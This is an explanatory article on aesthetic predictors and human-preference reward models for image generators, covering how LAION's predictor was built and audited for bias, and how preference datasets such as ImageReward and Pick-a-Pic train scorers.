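# Aesthetic Scores and Human-Preference Models as Reward Signals for Image Generation

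## What aesthetic scores are and how image generators use them

An aesthetic score is a computer model's numerical prediction of how much people will like a picture. Developers of text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt, use these scores to choose training pictures, pick one output from several, tune the generator and compare it with other generators. A scoring model used in any of these ways is called a reward model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

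### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

Diffusion models, a very common kind of text-to-image model, turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a technical report on a generator with 4 billion parameters, sets out a typical recipe. An encoder first compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latents, in which one cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A language model turns the caption into numbers as well. The developers then mix the latents $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

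$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean picture, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to $z-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the picture.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, computes that direction for the user's prompt, moves a short way along it and repeats. The standard *Mage-Flow* models take 20 or 30 steps, and a faster version takes 4. A decoder then turns the latents into pixels. This variant is called flow matching. Older diffusion models usually predict the noise itself, but the difference matters little for scoring.

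The network learns to imitate its training pictures, including dull and blurry ones, and nothing in the procedure accounts for beauty. Developers therefore have a reason to choose the training pictures carefully. The result also depends a good deal on the starting noise, since the same prompt with new noise produces a different picture, sometimes a much better one.

### From a picture to a single number

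Many scorers are built on CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts to vectors in one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pictures and their accompanying texts from the internet. Its two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, each output an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. In each training batch of 32,768 pictures and their texts, the objective rewards a small angle between the embeddings of a picture and its own text, and a large angle for every mismatched pair. A photograph of a dog ends up near the words "a photo of a dog" and near other photographs of dogs. Since captions often mention style, medium and mood, the embedding presumably captures some of that too.

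An aesthetic predictor can be a very small addition to this. Take the embedding $e$ of a picture, multiply each of its numbers by a weight, and add up the results:

$$s = w \cdot e + b$$

The developer collects pictures that people have rated, say from 1 to 10, and fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $s$ is close to the ratings. *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a predictor of this form, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022. The small model takes only the CLIP embedding as input, so a flaw that CLIP leaves out of the embedding, such as a malformed hand, cannot lower the score.

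An aesthetic predictor also doesn't process the prompt. If a user asks for a rusty car and the generator returns a lovely beach, the beach gets the same high score it would get for any other prompt. A preference model takes the prompt as a second input and learns from human choices between pictures. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are the best-known examples. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias at the End of the Score* that such models have to cover alignment with the prompt, looks, style and the annotators' own cultural preferences. The model combines all of these into one score. Including the prompt matters most when a user wants a picture that is grainy, harsh or ugly on purpose. An aesthetic predictor can't distinguish such a picture from a failed one, whereas a preference model has the information to do so, though its score may not reflect it.

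A newer option is to have a general vision-language model, a chatbot-like system that accepts pictures, rate the images. In *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), the judge model places each picture in one of four bands between 0 and 100, separately for aesthetics, technical quality, richness of structure and prompt following. The final score is the average of the bands, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. The developers' written criteria replace much of the human voting that the other two designs rely on.

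### Why developers want a score, and where the idea came from

A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, and it can run a program to see whether it works. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that picture quality has no such check. One training run in *Mage-Flow* includes both situations. When a prompt asks for written words in the picture, a text-recognition program reads the result and compares it with the words in the prompt. When a prompt concerns visual quality, there is nothing to compare the picture with, so the developers use a vision-language model's assessment of lighting, composition, colour harmony and similar qualities. People could assess the pictures instead, but a training run needs far more assessments than they can supply at an affordable price.

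Photo software had to judge how appealing images were long before image generators did. Early researchers wrote formulas for photographers' rules of thumb, such as the rule of thirds and colour harmony. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) then provided about 255,000 photographs with their votes from online contests, which was enough data for later researchers to train models to predict appeal.

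The most influential model to come out of it was NIMA. Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, took networks that already recognized objects and replaced the last layer with ten outputs, one for each possible vote from 1 to 10. The network thus predicts the whole spread of votes, and its training error compares the cumulative shares of the real votes $p$ and the predicted votes $\hat p$:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,\hat p)=\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big|\mathrm{CDF}_{p}(k)-\mathrm{CDF}_{\hat p}(k)\big|^{r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

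with $N=10$ and $r=2$. Under this measure a prediction of 6 for a photograph that everyone gave a 7 costs much less than a prediction of 2. The best version's average scores correlated at 0.64 with the voters' averages, where 1 would be perfect. For the spread of the votes, that is, for how much people disagreed about a photograph, the correlation was only 0.23. So NIMA was a fair guide to what contest voters liked on average and a poor one to where their tastes parted.

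Talebi and Milanfar also used the score to choose settings for a contrast tool. They ran photographs through the tool at 6 levels of detail, 11 of shadow and 11 of brightness, which makes 726 versions of each, and picked the version with the highest score. The chosen versions tended to have high contrast and boosted detail. They considered this consistent with the contest ratings, and it may well be, but they did not ask people to judge the 726 versions. They also suggested using the score directly in training an enhancement program. *Automated Deep Photo Style Transfer* (2019) did something similar. It added 10 minus the NIMA score to the error that its program minimizes, so that the program altered each picture in ways that raised the score.

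Aesthetic predictors began using generated images in 2022, when LAION trained its predictor partly on ratings of AI-made pictures. Research on rating photographs has continued since. *Beyond Absolute Scores* (2026) has a model reason about a picture's overall appeal, its defects and the effect of possible edits, then rate it from 0 to 10 to four decimal places. That is very precise for a subjective judgment, and unlike NIMA, neither this model nor LAION's predictor tries to predict how much people will disagree about a picture.

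### Five places where a score enters

Developers first use aesthetic scores to filter training data. Web collections contain billions of pictures, and many developers discard those that score below a cut-off. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, was trained on pictures that LAION's predictor rated 5 or higher, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, lists aesthetic scoring among the filters for the more recent Qwen-Image. *Mage-Flow* raises its cut-off from 4.5 to 6.5 by the last stage of training, so that the model learns from a broad range of pictures before concentrating on more polished ones. *OverLay++* (2026), a dataset of crowded scenes, still uses LAION's 2022 predictor, with a threshold of 5.98. *Intern Lumina U2* keeps the top 70% by aesthetic score among pictures that have passed its checks on text and prompt following; in its two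 main photograph sources, a little under half of the pictures pass all the filters. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains its own scorer on pairwise judgments, from people or from models, and uses it to mix training sets of differing quality from a pool of 600 million pictures.

Not all developers filter training images by aesthetic score. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset cut from about 5 billion images to 3 billion by removing duplicates and AI-generated pictures. Based on preliminary experiments, the team added no further filter and instead mentioned blur and watermarks in the captions. The report argues against filtering in general, not aesthetic scores in particular, but an aesthetic cut-off, like other filters, narrows the range of pictures.

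After a generator is trained, a system can use a score to choose among its pictures. In best-of-n selection, the system generates n pictures from n samples of noise and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator does not change, so the chosen picture is always one it could have produced by chance.

Noise optimization goes further. Abdel Magid and colleagues write the goal as

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G_\theta(\varepsilon,p),\,p\big)$$

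where $G_\theta$ is the generator, $p$ the prompt, $\varepsilon$ the starting noise and $R$ the reward model. The program makes a picture, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, applies it and starts again, while a second term keeps the noise statistically ordinary. The generator stays fixed here as well. But the search no longer waits for luck, and it can arrive at pictures that a user would practically never get from random noise.

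Fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so it affects every later user, whatever they ask for. In *Mage-Flow*, the current model makes a group of pictures for each prompt, a scorer grades them, and training shifts the model toward the higher-scoring pictures and away from the lower-scoring ones. About 4,000 of the 20,000 prompts in this phase concern aesthetic quality.

Finally, researchers use aesthetic scores for evaluation, reporting the average score of a generator's outputs as a sign of progress. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that LAION's predictor is used both to select training data and to grade results. A generator trained on images that a predictor scored highly will tend to score well on that predictor, so a high score is weak evidence of anything beyond the effect of that training.

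Public leaderboards avoid this circularity by asking people. On Arena, visitors choose between outputs without knowing which model made them, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese digest of the rankings, reported that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the image list in 11th place at the end of November with 1,296 points, and cautioned that the ratings reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. For example, in the human comparison in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, each model gets half a win when a rater marks both pictures as bad, so a higher rating does not establish that a generator made good pictures.

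### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the thing one wants. Suppose a call centre manager wants customers to get help, and pays staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. The number will go up, partly because staff hang up on customers with difficult problems. Finished calls were a reasonable sign that customers were getting help until people's pay depended on them.

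Reward hacking is the same failure in a trained model. Hong and colleagues define it as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective. For image generators, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse. In a milder form, scores rise but quality stays the same. A score can be imperfect without reward hacking taking place. It may rank ordinary pictures sensibly and fail only on strange ones that were rare among the rated examples, but noise optimization and fine-tuning are both good at finding those.

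Catching the failure requires a judgment that was not used in the optimization, either from people or from another scorer, called a held-out reward. With taste, it is also unclear what the true objective should be. Murray and colleagues warned in 2012 that it is hard to understand what a model trained on votes captures without the context in which people voted. They also found that photographs that split the voters were often unconventional. A generator could match the average vote perfectly and still serve many people badly, and comparing it with the average would not reveal this.

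### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers have studied these scores with several methods, which answer different questions. Records of how a scorer was built show whose ratings went into it, and running it over a large collection shows which pictures pass a cut-off, but neither establishes what a generator will do after training on the pictures that pass. Preference votes show which of two pictures a particular crowd chose. Theoretical work can derive when optimizing an imperfect score must backfire, provided its assumptions hold for real scorers. Measuring the effect on a generator requires a training experiment, such as those of Hong and colleagues, who optimized one score at a time and tracked the others. Controlled edits, which change a picture's colour or a person's apparent race and keep the rest fixed as far as possible, isolate what changes a score. Prompts that deliberately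 ask for an unpolished picture test whether a score is higher for pictures that match the request or for conventionally polished ones. Comparisons between artists and other raters help show whether there is a single taste to predict. Developers' reports are often the only source on what goes into released products, and they can omit important details. For example, Taylor and colleagues cite the model card of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which mentions "filtered publicly available data" but doesn't name the filter.

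## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor: its records and a large-scale audit

LAION's predictor is one of the few scorers whose history outsiders can follow, from the people who rated pictures to the pictures that later passed its cut-offs. Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor by running it over large picture collections and counting what scored well. They also used trace ethnography, reconstructing the predictor's development from code, datasets, a blog post and an old video. It is hard to establish whether the ratings explain the audit's results.

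### How the predictor computes a score

LAION built two versions of the predictor. For V1, volunteers rated the attractiveness of 4,000 AI-generated images from 0 to 10, according to LAION's project page, though LAION's founder, Schuhmann, gives the number as 5,000. The developers then fitted a linear model to the images' CLIP embeddings. The results encouraged Schuhmann to gather more ratings and train V2, the model people now usually mean by "the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor".

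For V2 he tried several small networks and used each to sort pictures from LAION's web collection. He kept the simplest one because its rankings looked best to him, although some of the others predicted the ratings with slightly lower error.

The design is visible in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, part of a toolbox of image-quality measures. The program passes a picture through CLIP, rescales the resulting 768 numbers so that the vector $e$ has length 1, and sends them through five layers with 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and finally 1 output. Networks normally have a non-linear step between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The code still contains lines for these steps, but with a mark in front that makes the computer skip them. Five weighted sums in a row collapse into the single one given earlier:

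$$s = W_5\big(W_4(W_3(W_2(W_1e+b_1)+b_2)+b_3)+b_4\big)+b_5 = w\cdot e+b$$

About 928,000 stored weights therefore do the work of 769. And since $e$ always has length 1, the score depends only on an angle:

$$s=\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta+b$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the picture's embedding and one fixed direction $w$. The smaller the angle, the higher the score. A model of this kind can't learn that grain suits a war photograph and spoils a product shot, unless CLIP's embedding already keeps the two cases apart. LAION used much the same idea in its picture search. The developers averaged the embeddings of pictures in each score band of V1, and a search could add such an average to the words of a query to bring up better-looking results.

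### From billions of links to 625,000 pictures

LAION-5B, the collection that the predictor filtered, is a list of 5.86 billion links to pictures on the web. Each comes with its alt text, the description that a web page's code can hold for an image. Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion pictures with English captions and published overlapping subsets:

| V2 score at least | Pictures | Share of the English collection |
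|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

About 0.05% of the pictures that pass the lowest cut-off also pass the highest. Raising the cut-off from 4.5 to 5 halves the collection, and raising it from 5 to 6 removes 98% of what is left, so near the top a few tenths of a point determine whether a picture is kept.

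For the first Stable Diffusion, Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and their team used a cut-off score of 5, which kept roughly the top quarter of images. Researchers have since used the much smaller subset with a cut-off of 6.5 to fine-tune generators, test training methods and build further datasets. Taylor and colleagues also cite a study of attacks on training data that defines "generation aesthetics" as the percentage of a model's outputs scoring above 6.5.

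These thresholds have no firm basis. LAION's developers wrote on the V1 page that, after looking at samples, they found it "pretty clear" that pictures scoring above 5 were good material for training generators. The two versions also use the scale differently, so a score of 6.5 means little unless one knows which version produced it. By the published counts, 43% of the English pictures scored above 5 on V1, against 25% on V2. About 55 million scored above 7 on V1, while only 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher on V2.

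### Three sets of ratings

Schuhmann trained V2 on three sets of pictures whose ratings came about in quite different ways. The figures are those of Taylor and colleagues.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 255,530 photographs | 146,372 AI-made pictures | 26,730 pictures from the web, largely logos |
| Ratings per picture, on average | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
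| Raters | members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| What a rating measures | merit as an entry on a set theme | liking, with no theme | liking, with no theme |
| Share of training pictures | 60% | 34% | 6% |

AVA comes from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and vote on one another's entries from 1 to 10. Murray and colleagues collected 1,447 contests, in which each photograph received between 78 and 549 votes.

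For Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, volunteers typed prompts to a program on the chat platform Discord and rated the pictures it returned. The developer, JD-P, wrote in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* that the data was meant for models that would steer generators toward what people prefer. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The dataset's documentation warns that participants were mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, probably in the United States and Europe, whose taste would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

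The program enlarged each picture with an upscaler that, as JD-P admits, "typically produces horribly artifacted upscales" but was still better than the public alternatives at the time. Some low ratings may well have been reactions to the upscaler's artifacts.

Published sizes for this set vary. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports over 238,000 pictures and over 176,000 ratings. The figures are consistent if many pictures were never rated, since 146,372 pictures with an average of 1.2 ratings each would have about 176,000 ratings. The discrepancy for LAION-Logos is harder to explain. Schuhmann's announcement mentions 15,000 pictures, a little over half the number Taylor and colleagues found in the file.

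Schuhmann added the logos so that the predictor could judge pictures with writing in them. The published file, *aesthetic logo ratings*, has two scores from each rater, one for how professional a picture looks and one for how much the rater likes it. One of the 18 volunteers rated every picture in the file's preview, which has a few dozen entries. Some of the averages combine very different scores. For example, one volunteer gave a logo for a hand-hygiene day 3 for both qualities and another gave it 7 for both, so the file lists it as a 5.

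Some entries are -1, presumably because the rater skipped the picture or thought it unsuitable, but the stored averages count them as real scores. One emblem received 3 and 5 for professionalism from two people and -1 from two others, so its average is 1.5. Unless Schuhmann removed such entries before training, the predictor learned to give some decent logos very low scores.

He has said that he put each set into the training data once because that suited his subjective taste. AVA holds about 53.7 million votes, or 99.6% of the ratings, and the other two sets together hold about 215,000. In training, however, each picture counts once, whether its score is the average of 210 votes or the opinion of one person on Discord. The two smaller sets therefore make up four in ten training pictures, though they hold only 0.4% of the ratings.

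Much of this is known only because Taylor and colleagues tracked down LAION-Logos, which Schuhmann's announcement does not link to. They eventually found the dataset through an unlisted video that he had posted on LAION's Discord server in 2022. In it he says that he made the predictor alone, that he can no longer find the "ugly code" he used to prepare the data, and that he would welcome volunteers to redo the work. Neither the photographers nor the voters in AVA had consented to this use, whereas the Simulacra volunteers released both pictures and ratings into the public domain.

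### What the averages leave out

Members of dpchallenge.com rate each photograph as an entry in a themed contest, such as "Skyscape" or "Fear", and the site ranks entries only against others in the same contest. The predictor's training data include the scores but not the themes, so a fine photograph that didn't fit its contest's theme enters the data as a mediocre one.

Average scores vary with a contest's theme. Murray and colleagues found that contest averages cluster near 5.5, the middle of the scale, and that the lowest belong to themes such as "At Rest" (4.75), "Despair" (4.79), "Fear" (4.80) and "Pain" (4.82). They concluded that gloomy or subdued themes bias votes downward. That may be right, but feelings are also hard to photograph, and these contests may have drawn weaker entries. The raw averages don't distinguish between these explanations, and in either case a model trained on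 them learns to give lower scores to the features that images of despair tend to share, perhaps dark rooms and bowed heads.

AVA records which contest each photograph belongs to, so Schuhmann could have subtracted each contest's average from the scores of its entries. But two of the five highest-scoring contests were open only to earlier prize-winners, and subtracting the average would treat their entries as no better, on average, than those in other contests.

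Averaging also hides disagreement among voters. One entry for the contest "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, so votes typically fell more than two points from the average. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. A bland photograph that nearly everyone rated 5 or 6 can get the same training score. The average is therefore least informative for unconventional pictures, which tend to split voters.

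Mixing the three sets adds another distortion. An average of about 200 votes is rarely extreme, and 99.77% of AVA's photographs average between 2 and 8. But a single volunteer can easily give a 10. Most of the very high scores in the training data therefore probably came from the two small groups of AI enthusiasts, even though photographers supplied most of the pictures.

### What the audit found in LAION's own collection

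Taylor and colleagues first compared the 1.2 billion pictures that score at least 4.5 with the 625,000 that score at least 6.5. In the larger set, the 25 most common web domains supply about 36% of the pictures, chiefly from online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. In the smaller set, the top 25 supply about 52%, and the domains new to the top 25 include sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px. The predictor thus often gives high scores to the work of people who make a living from pictures and who did not agree to the collection.

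They then searched the captions for words about identity. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. They describe it in words, and the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,H)=\log\frac{P(t,H)}{P(t)\,P(H)}=\log\frac{P(t\mid H)}{P(t)}$$

where $t$ means that a caption contains the term and $H$ that the picture scores 6.5 or more. A value of zero means that the term is as common among the high scorers as in the whole set. For "latino" and its variants the value is -0.95. Taylor and colleagues do not state which logarithm they used. With base 2, the term appears 52% as often as chance would predict, and with the natural logarithm 39% as often.

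The shortfall is small in absolute numbers. The 6.5 subset has 26 captions that contain the term, where chance would have given about 50 or 67. Terms for LGBTQ+ people are also rarer than chance predicts, with 102 captions for "gay", 20 for "lesbian", 9 for "transgender", 2 for "bisexual" and none for "non-binary". "Woman" or "women" has the highest value of all the terms and is also the most frequent, with 15,706 captions. Terms for men are less common than chance predicts. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians are over-represented, and those that mention Jews or Muslims are under-represented.

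I would not read too much into some of these differences, and neither should anyone who looks at how the search works.

The search for "white" also has a value of -0.95, with 9,617 captions, but it matches white roses and black-and-white prints as readily as white people. Taylor and colleagues note that captions seldom mention that someone is white. "Hindu" and "Buddhist" may appear in captions of temples, which are common in travel photography. The comparison also includes only pictures that had already scored at least 4.5, so it cannot measure what the first cut removed.

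The result for women is based on far more captions but has a similar weakness. A caption containing "woman" may belong to a softly lit studio portrait, and one containing "man" to a news photograph, so the predictor could be responding to the lighting. Controlled edits, covered in a later section, can separate the effect of gender from that of lighting.

### Museum pictures and paintings

The museum collections come with curators' records, which are a better guide to content than alt text. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, and 3,284 reached 6. A selection of departments shows how unevenly these are spread:

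| Department | Pictures | Median score | Share at 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

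Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, a habit of judging all art by white Western taste. No work from Africa, Oceania, the Islamic world or ancient Egypt reached 6.5. But European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median score as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, which Western taste has revered for centuries, comes last. A photograph of a vase against a plain background seems to score badly wherever the vase was made. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may partly explain the results, and judging by these scores, it seems to explain much of them.

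Flatness probably doesn't fully explain the high scores. The 177 top works include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The Asian Art department has exactly 60 works at this level, so these appear to be the woodblock prints, and none of the department's Chinese or Indian paintings, which are also flat, scored as high. Hokusai and Hiroshige, both famous for landscapes, made 55 of the 60 prints. A fair test of cultural bias would compare paintings of similar subjects from different traditions, photographed in the same way, but the museum's departments don't allow for that.

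The WikiArt collection, which avoids the problem of objects, has 81,444 works labeled by genre and style, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that score 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scores 6 or higher. Edouard Cortès, a painter of French street scenes, has 208 of his 214 works at 6.5 or above and a median score of 7.09. Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes, has 168 of 170 works at 6.5 or above, while Picasso has 1 of 762 and Dalí and Warhol have none.

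Two painters, Cortès and Blanchard, account for 376 high-scoring works, about one in six of the high scorers in the whole collection. If all their works are labeled "cityscape", then 12% of cityscapes reach 6.5 with them included. Without them, the share is 4%, the same as for landscapes. The higher share for cityscapes may therefore be due to these two painters rather than to the subject.

The result for abstract art is much more robust. Like the high-scoring works, the abstract ones are flat, and they come from much the same period and largely the same culture, so neither the medium nor a Western bias explains their very low scores. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor measures photorealism, but that doesn't quite fit their own data: Impressionist works have a median of 5.89, against 5.87 for Realist ones, Hokusai's prints are hardly photorealistic, and thousands of sharp photographs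 of museum objects score below 5. "Recognizable scenes of a conventional kind" would be a closer description of what the predictor favors.

The WikiArt scores also complicate the claim that the predictor reproduces a "male gaze", which Taylor and colleagues base mainly on captions that mention women. In AVA, four of the five contests with the most votes per picture involved nudes or lingerie, which suggests something about the voters. Yet only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings score 6.5 or higher, and their median of 5.45 is well below that of portraits. If the predictor favored women's bodies as such, these paintings should have scored higher.

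The audit focuses on a cut-off of 6.5, but the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures scoring 5 or higher. Abstract paintings have a median score of 4.94, so a filter at 5 would have removed slightly more than half of them. At the museum, 15 of the 19 departments have medians below 5 and would have lost more than half of their pictures. These losses are large, but much smaller than those at 6.5, which excludes almost all of these pictures. Measuring how much the filter changed the generator's output would require training a second generator without it.

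### Do the raters explain the results?

The sources of the training pictures and ratings may explain the predictor's preferences. Photographers supplied most of the pictures, and the predictor gives high scores to landscapes and portraits. Western paintings also score well, and the raters were mostly Western. Caldas Vianna (2023), in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, had already argued that such scores reflect the taste of a narrow group with computers, internet access and an interest in AI art, and called for ratings from the Global South and from people who don't use computers.

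The inference is plausible but untested in these studies. Taylor and colleagues quote the anthropologist Nick Seaver's warning that audits cannot explain conclusively how a disparity came about. No survey established who the AVA voters were, and Taylor and colleagues' evidence about them is indirect: the site was in English, and less than a third of the world's population was online before 2012.

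CLIP may also be a source of the bias, because it was trained on web images that have their own imbalances. If CLIP places abstract paintings close to wallpaper samples, for example, ratings from a more varied group might change the paintings' scores less than hoped.

An easy check is to score Cortès and Picasso with V1, which LAION trained only on AI-made pictures. If V1 also puts Cortès far above Picasso, AVA's contest photographers can't be the main cause. A more thorough experiment would retrain the predictor with one rating set left out, or with AVA's scores adjusted for theme, and score the museum collections each time. This would take very little compute because the model is so small.

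Taylor and colleagues also write that LAION designed the predictor to the taste of one man, its founder Schuhmann. The records support a weaker claim. Schuhmann chose the design and the mix of data by eye, but the weights were fitted to the scores of more than 400,000 pictures, nearly all rated by other people. How much his choices changed the rankings is unknown, because he did not publish the rankings that the rejected versions produced.

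### How much current models depend on it

LAION had not released a successor to the predictor by January 2026, when Taylor and colleagues finished their study. The predictor remains easy to use. IQA-PyTorch includes it, and the benchmark toolkit WIBE has an aesthetic score based on the same code. Developers of generators have used it on private data as well as on LAION's, and Taylor and colleagues mention the 2024 generator PixArt-Σ as an example. In 2026 some developers, including the makers of OverLay++, still filter with it, while others have moved to newer scorers.

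For many other models, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer used the predictor. Lawsuits and criticism over LAION's data have made companies reluctant to describe their training sets. The wording on the model card of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for example, is vague enough to fit this predictor, a newer one or no aesthetic filter at all. The predictor can also influence a model indirectly, when a developer fine-tunes it on a public dataset that someone else selected with the predictor.

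## Preference models learned from human choices between images

Preference models learn from people's choices between images. Someone looks at two images for the same prompt and picks one, and the model learns to give that image the higher score. This avoids a problem with ratings on a scale, which depend on how strict the rater is. One volunteer's 5 may express the same liking as another's 7, and LAION's predictor learned from both numbers unadjusted. Choices still depend on who makes them and what the developers told those people to look for, and the main datasets differ a good deal in both.

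### From choices to scores

Nearly all preference models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each picture has a score $r$, and the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When two images have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring image's chance rises to about 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. The Elo ratings on public leaderboards follow the same curve in different units, and a gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

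During training, the model scores both pictures of a pair, the winner $w$ and the loser $l$, and the program calculates a loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(w)-r(l)\big)=\log\big(1+e^{\,r(l)-r(w)}\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the winner's score is higher by 1, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 1.31 if the loser's score is higher by 1. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs, so the scores change most for pairs where the loser scores far above the winner.

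Some papers describe the loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual choice. *HPSv3* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two forms are equivalent when a pair has a clear winner. (One step of the derivation has the two scores in the wrong order, but the result is right.) The divergence form can also handle ties by setting the target to 50% for each picture, which pulls the two scores together.

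The loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, so training does not directly determine how scores compare across prompts. The scores can still be used to compare two generators on the same prompts, but there is less basis for applying one cut-off to all prompts, as developers do with aesthetic predictors.

The formula also treats disagreement between people as closeness in quality. Suppose 73% of raters choose A and 27% choose B. The average loss over their votes is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. The model would learn the same gap if every rater only slightly preferred A and chose it 73% of the time. A sizeable minority who firmly prefer B therefore only makes the gap smaller.

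Scores can't represent some patterns of taste. If three raters rank three pictures ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best the model can do is score all three pictures equally.

### Three datasets from 2023

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data-labelling company and turned away applicants whose choices on a test differed too much from those of the researchers and the other annotators. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion, and each came with four to nine pictures. Annotators rated every picture from 1 to 7 for prompt alignment, fidelity and overall quality, ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, and then ranked the pictures. The software rejected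 any ranking that contradicted the ratings.

The written instructions put fidelity and harmlessness above prompt alignment for most tasks. Fidelity meant that things looked as they should: Spider-Man has two legs, a unicorn has one horn, and people eat noodles with utensils. The top mark also required the picture to be beautiful. Harmful pictures included any that caused the viewer psychological discomfort.

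The dataset's 136,892 pairs come from 8,878 rankings, each usually made by one annotator. A ranking yields about 15 pairs on average, so the dataset contains far fewer separate judgments than pairs.

ImageReward builds on BLIP, which, like CLIP, relates images to text. ImageReward combines the features of the image and the prompt, and a small network turns them into a score. ImageReward matched the human choice in 65.1% of 6,399 test pairs, compared with 57.4% for LAION's predictor and 50% for guessing. On a separate set of 778 pairs, two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time. ImageReward therefore predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have, though the test prompts came from annotators who agreed especially well with the researchers. The researchers also used ImageReward to train a generator with a method called ReFL, which the next section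 explains.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) wanted choices from people with a real interest in the result, so for *Pick-a-Pic* they built a web app in which users typed their own prompts, received two pictures, and clicked on the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chose again. Users had no written criteria to follow. The training set contains 583,747 choices by 4,375 users, whom the team found through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The pictures came from versions of Stable Diffusion.

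PickScore, the model they trained on these choices, is a fine-tuned CLIP. Its score is the match between the embedding of the prompt $x$ and that of the picture $y$, multiplied by a learned constant $T$:

$$s(x,y)=E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)\cdot T$$

On 500 test choices, PickScore scored 70.5% and the human "experts" scored 68.0%, which Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman performance. The scoring gives half a point when either the user or the model, but not both, declares a tie, so guessing scores 56.8%, the same as LAION's predictor.

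The word "superhuman" needs some care because the experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, were guessing what a stranger wanted from a prompt that may have left out much of the idea. Kirstain and colleagues make this point too. The lead is also small for a test of this size, where chance can easily shift a result by 2 points. The reported margin of 0.142 reflects only differences between training runs.

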